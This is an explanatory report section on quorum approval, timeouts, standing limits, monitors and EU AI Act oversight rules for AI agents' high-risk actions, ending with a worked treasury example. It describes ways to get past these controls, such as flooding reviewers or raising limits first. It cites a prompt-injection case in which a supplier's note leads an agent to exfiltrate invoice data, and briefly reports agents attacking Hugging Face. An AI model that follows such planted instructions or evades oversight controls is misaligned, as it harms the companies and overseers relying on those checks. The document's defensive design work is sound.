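The strictest approach is to halt the agent before each rare, irreversible action until a quorum approves it. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) specifies how this could work. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft comes from Schrock's own company, is not a standard, and expires on 10 March 2027.

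1. A policy lists the people who may approve the action, the role of each, and how many of them must do so.
2. Each signer uses a key on their own device to sign a digital fingerprint of one exact action, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different one.
3. Software checks that the signers and their keys are all different, and that none of the signers requested the action.
4. If any check fails, the agent may not act.

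In threshold mode, any m of the n listed people can approve. In ordered mode, they must sign in the order of the list, for example a programme officer, then an authorising official, then an inspector general. An ordered 3-of-5 rule accepts only the first three people on the list, so it works like 3-of-3. If each signer is independently unavailable 5% of the time, the ordered rule has a 14% chance of lockout, against 0.12% for an ordinary 3-of-5 rule.

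By default, all the signatures must arrive within 15 minutes of the first. This gives an attacker who already has some approvals little time to get the rest, but honest signers must also reply quickly. If they take an hour on average, a 3-of-5 group gets its second and third signatures within the window only 21% of the time. If they average ten minutes, the figure is 96%. A policy can set a longer window.

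The window relies on the times written in the signatures, which someone could backdate. Schrock therefore requires the organisation that carries out the action to enforce a separate expiry time, using a clock it trusts. His only provision for absent signers is to list more people than the threshold needs, and if three signatures are required, two authorise nothing. A refusal is final for the person who gives it, but the test counts only approvals, so if three others approve under a 3-of-5 rule, the organisation must decide how much weight to give the refusal.

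Schrock says policies must reserve quorums for "genuinely high-consequence, low-frequency actions", since adding people who approve without looking can make matters worse. He suggests recording how long each signer had the request open and discounting approvals that came within seconds. When signers approve a high-value action in a set order, he also wants each to see the earlier decisions. This makes it harder to tell each signer a different story, though the earlier signatures may also reassure later signers.

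### When the deadline passes

Every rule that makes an agent wait also needs a timeout rule, which determines what happens if the quorum hasn't answered by the deadline. If a 3-of-5 group has an hour to decide and its signers take an hour on average to reply, then 26% of requests time out.

- If the agent must give up, 26% of legitimate requests fail, but an attacker gains nothing from the delay.
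- If the request passes to a second group of five with another hour, about 7% of requests still time out, or more if a holiday keeps both groups away.
- If the agent may go ahead, no legitimate request fails, but 26% of harmful ones take effect without a quorum.

When requests take effect after timing out, an attacker can get some through without review by sending more than the group can handle. If 1,000 arrive in a day and the group can review 20, the other 980 time out and take effect.

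Refusal is the safer default for a payment, because the company can usually pay later. It is less safe for an agent halfway through moving a customer database, because stopping there might leave two incomplete copies. The group should approve the whole move before it starts, or require the agent to work in steps it can safely leave unfinished.

### Limits that people set and software enforces

A quorum can also approve a standing limit on amount, scope or duration and leave software to check each action against it. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a program that allows an action, refuses it or defers it to a person. On one ordinary workstation, it took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to decide and could handle 7,800 actions a minute. In 200 tests of timeouts and an emergency stop, it always refused or deferred. The program's maker reported these results, which measure speed and reliability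 but not whether the limits are sensible. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a similar program that can attach conditions to a permission, including human approval.

With standing limits, the signers' workload depends on how often the limits change, not on how fast the agents work. Changing a limit must require at least as many signatures as the largest action the limit could allow. Otherwise an attacker could avoid the signature requirement for that action by raising the limit first.

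The main objection is that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. An agent with a limit of $10,000 per payment can move $10 million in 1,000 payments. A daily limit of $100,000 per agent stops that, but fifty agents can still move $5 million a day between them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the main unsolved problems are bounds on combined actions and enforcement at the moment an agent acts.

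Limits on money at least add up in an obvious way, but limits on other actions don't always. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows the problem.

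Hossain and colleagues tested whether people catch such requests. They gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them harmful, and varied what the volunteers saw. The last column below is calculated from their results, assuming that five signers make errors independently.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Harmful requests a 3-of-5 group would stop |
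|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 41% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 62% |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 80% |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 91% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The summary's additional benefit is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, the summary and the log did equally badly, with 7 of 30 harmful requests approved. Still, a group that now shows its signers only a short description would probably gain more from a better display than from a higher threshold.

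Software can track the same history. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records which files went into which, so a report built from raw invoice rows still counts as containing them. It caught 89.2% of 120 harmful steps. When the monitor could also block actions, one agent's rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A standing limit on data therefore needs such a monitor, and a quorum that approves the limit should know that the monitor missed about one harmful step in ten in this test.

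### Stopping first, or holding an action before it is final

A company can adapt Buterin's rule for rollup councils to its AI agents by letting one signer halt them but requiring a full quorum to restart them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to have a stop control that lets the people overseeing them bring them to a halt "in a safe state".

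An agent that acts every few seconds can do a great deal before a person stops it, so software often has to stop it first. A clearance period, which delays each action for a set time as a vault delays a withdrawal, helps only if people notice the problem in time. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, so a 24-hour clearance period would have expired almost a week too early. Such an intrusion also doesn't pass through a bank or blockchain that could delay it.

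Clearance periods also add up. If an agent's work takes ten payments, each dependent on the one before, a 24-hour hold on each adds ten days to the job.

Halting one company's agents does not halt the agents they deal with. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents from different organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The failures they examine also include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". If a company's agent has already sent data to a supplier's agent, it is too late for the company's stop button, and the supplier needs one too.

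### Slowing the agents down

A company can also slow its agents to the pace of the people who oversee them. The delay depends on how many of the agents' decisions need approval. If an agent makes a decision every 80 seconds, as the Anthropic figures in the last section suggest, and a 3-of-5 group takes 47 minutes to approve a request, the agent could have made about 35 decisions while waiting for one approval.

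| Decisions that need approval | Share of time the agent is idle |
|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3% |
| One in 100 | 26% |
| One in ten | 78% |

If agents request approval for one in 1,000 actions, a group that can review 20 requests a day could support about 19 agents working around the clock. A company with thousands of agents would have to switch most of them off, hire many more signers or send them fewer requests.

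Competition pushes towards the last option. If two companies sell the same service and only one makes its agents wait, that company delivers later or at a higher price, and its managers will want to reclassify decisions as routine. A rule that binds both companies would remove much of this pressure. The AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. It sets no speed limit, but a provider would struggle to argue that people effectively oversee a system that acts faster than they can follow.

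### AI systems as co-signers

An AI system could reply within seconds, so letting one sign would shorten the wait. If a 3-of-5 group lets an AI system supply one of the three approvals, only two of the five people need to approve, and the average wait falls from 47 minutes to 27.

A group that replaces its third human signer with an AI co-signer loses more protection than it may expect. With q = 1%, the chance that at least two of five people are compromised is 0.098%, against 0.001% for at least three. If a harmful request also fools the co-signer 10% of the time, independently of the people, the chance of capture is about 0.01%, ten times the chance with three people. But the co-signer may run on the same model as the agent it checks, or read the same planted instructions. If such a shared cause fools it half the time, and it is otherwise fooled 10% of the time, the chance of capture is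 0.054%, more than half the risk of relying on two people alone.

It is safer to require the AI system's approval in addition to three human ones. This never makes capture more likely, but an AI co-signer that wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests raises the chance of lockout from 0.12% to about 5%. The group could let four of the five people overrule it. The co-signer should also rely on different information. For example, Hossain and colleagues' monitor reads a record of the agent's actions and never the agent's own account of them.

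An AI co-signer cannot count towards the threshold in Schrock's draft, which requires distinct people.

### The EU's two-person rule

The AI Act, one of the few laws to set a threshold for decisions based on AI, has a similar requirement for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system recognising faces in a crowd. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines the term as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database.

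Under Article 14(5), the organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The threshold is therefore m = 2, with no fixed n and no deadline for confirmation.

Two people who look at the same blurred photograph and the same high confidence score may make the same mistake. The word "separately" helps, but the paragraph does not require them to use different evidence.

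The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The police face a different requirement when they identify people in public places in real time. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, a law firm's copy of a passage from the Act's preamble, a judge or an independent authority must authorise each use, in principle beforehand. If urgency makes that impossible, the police may start before they have authorisation.

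The two-person rule does not apply yet. The European Union's July 2026 amendments to the Act left Article 14 unchanged but postponed its application to these systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### A treasury run by an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills, about 1,000 a day averaging $2,000 each. The company has seven signers and could use the following rules.

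| Decision | Approval needed | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payment of up to $50,000 | Software, under a standing limit | None | Not applicable |
| Monthly renewal of the standing limit | 5-of-7 | Seven days | Only wages and taxes continue |
| Transfer of $2 million | 5-of-7 | 24 hours | The transfer fails, and an employee may resubmit it once |
| Change of signers | 6-of-7 | 14 days | The current signers stay |

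Checking routine payments under even a 2-of-7 rule would take 333 hours a day at ten minutes per check, but seven people with two hours each have only 14. The quorum therefore approves limits of $50,000 per payment, $3 million a day in total, and $100,000 a day to all new recipients combined. An old recipient whose bank details change counts as new. The limit on new recipients matters most because a thief who takes control of the agent needs it to pay an unfamiliar account. Over three days, the thief could take at most $300,000 instead of $9 million.

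Payments to new recipients also wait 24 hours, and any signer can stop the agent during that time. If each of the seven has an independent 50% chance of noticing a suspicious payment on the daily list, the chance that all seven miss it is 0.8%. The company still pays wages and taxes during a stop, so restarting the agent can wait for five signatures. Renewing the limit also takes five signatures, because the agent can move far more in a month under the limit than in one large transfer.

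**The large transfer.** Here Sah's formula gives the threshold. If the signers do as well as the volunteers who saw the summary, each approves 24% of harmful transfers and refuses 14% of legitimate ones. Suppose that drills show that each signer also misses the 24-hour deadline 10% of the time. The chance that a signer fails to approve a legitimate transfer is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.86, or about 23%. If a failed transfer costs $2,000 in delay and there is one harmful request for every 100 legitimate ones, then c = (2,000,000 / 2,000) × (1 / 100) = 10, and

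K = [ln 10 + 7 × ln(0.76 / 0.23)] / ln[(0.76 × 0.77) / (0.24 × 0.23)] = 4.5

Rounding up gives 5-of-7, which is the best rule for transfers between about $590,000 and $6.2 million and lets through 1.1% of harmful transfers. If the signers saw only a short description, as in the first row of the earlier table, the same rule would let through 32%.

The rule also blocks 20% of legitimate transfers, mostly because signers refuse them by mistake. The company therefore lets an employee, but not the agent, explain a blocked transfer and resubmit it. If the two rounds are independent, 4% of legitimate transfers are blocked twice, and 2.1% of harmful ones get through.

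When signers take an hour on average to reply, the fifth signature arrives after 66 minutes, and reading adds about half an hour. A 24-hour deadline leaves signers time to sleep. Two such transfers a week take each signer an hour, a light enough load that they should stay attentive. Ten a day would take each signer five hours, and the company would have to raise the $50,000 limit.

**A change of signers** needs six of the seven signatures, one more than a transfer, so that five captured signers cannot expel the other two. The agent may not request one. With a 24-hour deadline and a 10% chance that each signer is absent, a 6-of-7 rule would have a 15% chance of lockout. The deadline is instead 14 days, which gives most people time to return from a trip or recover from an illness. If the chance of absence falls to 2%, the chance of lockout falls to 0.8%. The company can wait this long because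 the current signers can keep approving transfers in the meantime.

Three of the seven signers can block a transfer, so no single event, such as a dispute with one employer or a fault in one supplier's software, should affect more than two of them. Two can block a change of signers, so if two die or leave, the other five can still approve transfers but cannot fill the empty seats. The company's board could then appoint replacements after a 30-day delay, unless three of the remaining signers object.
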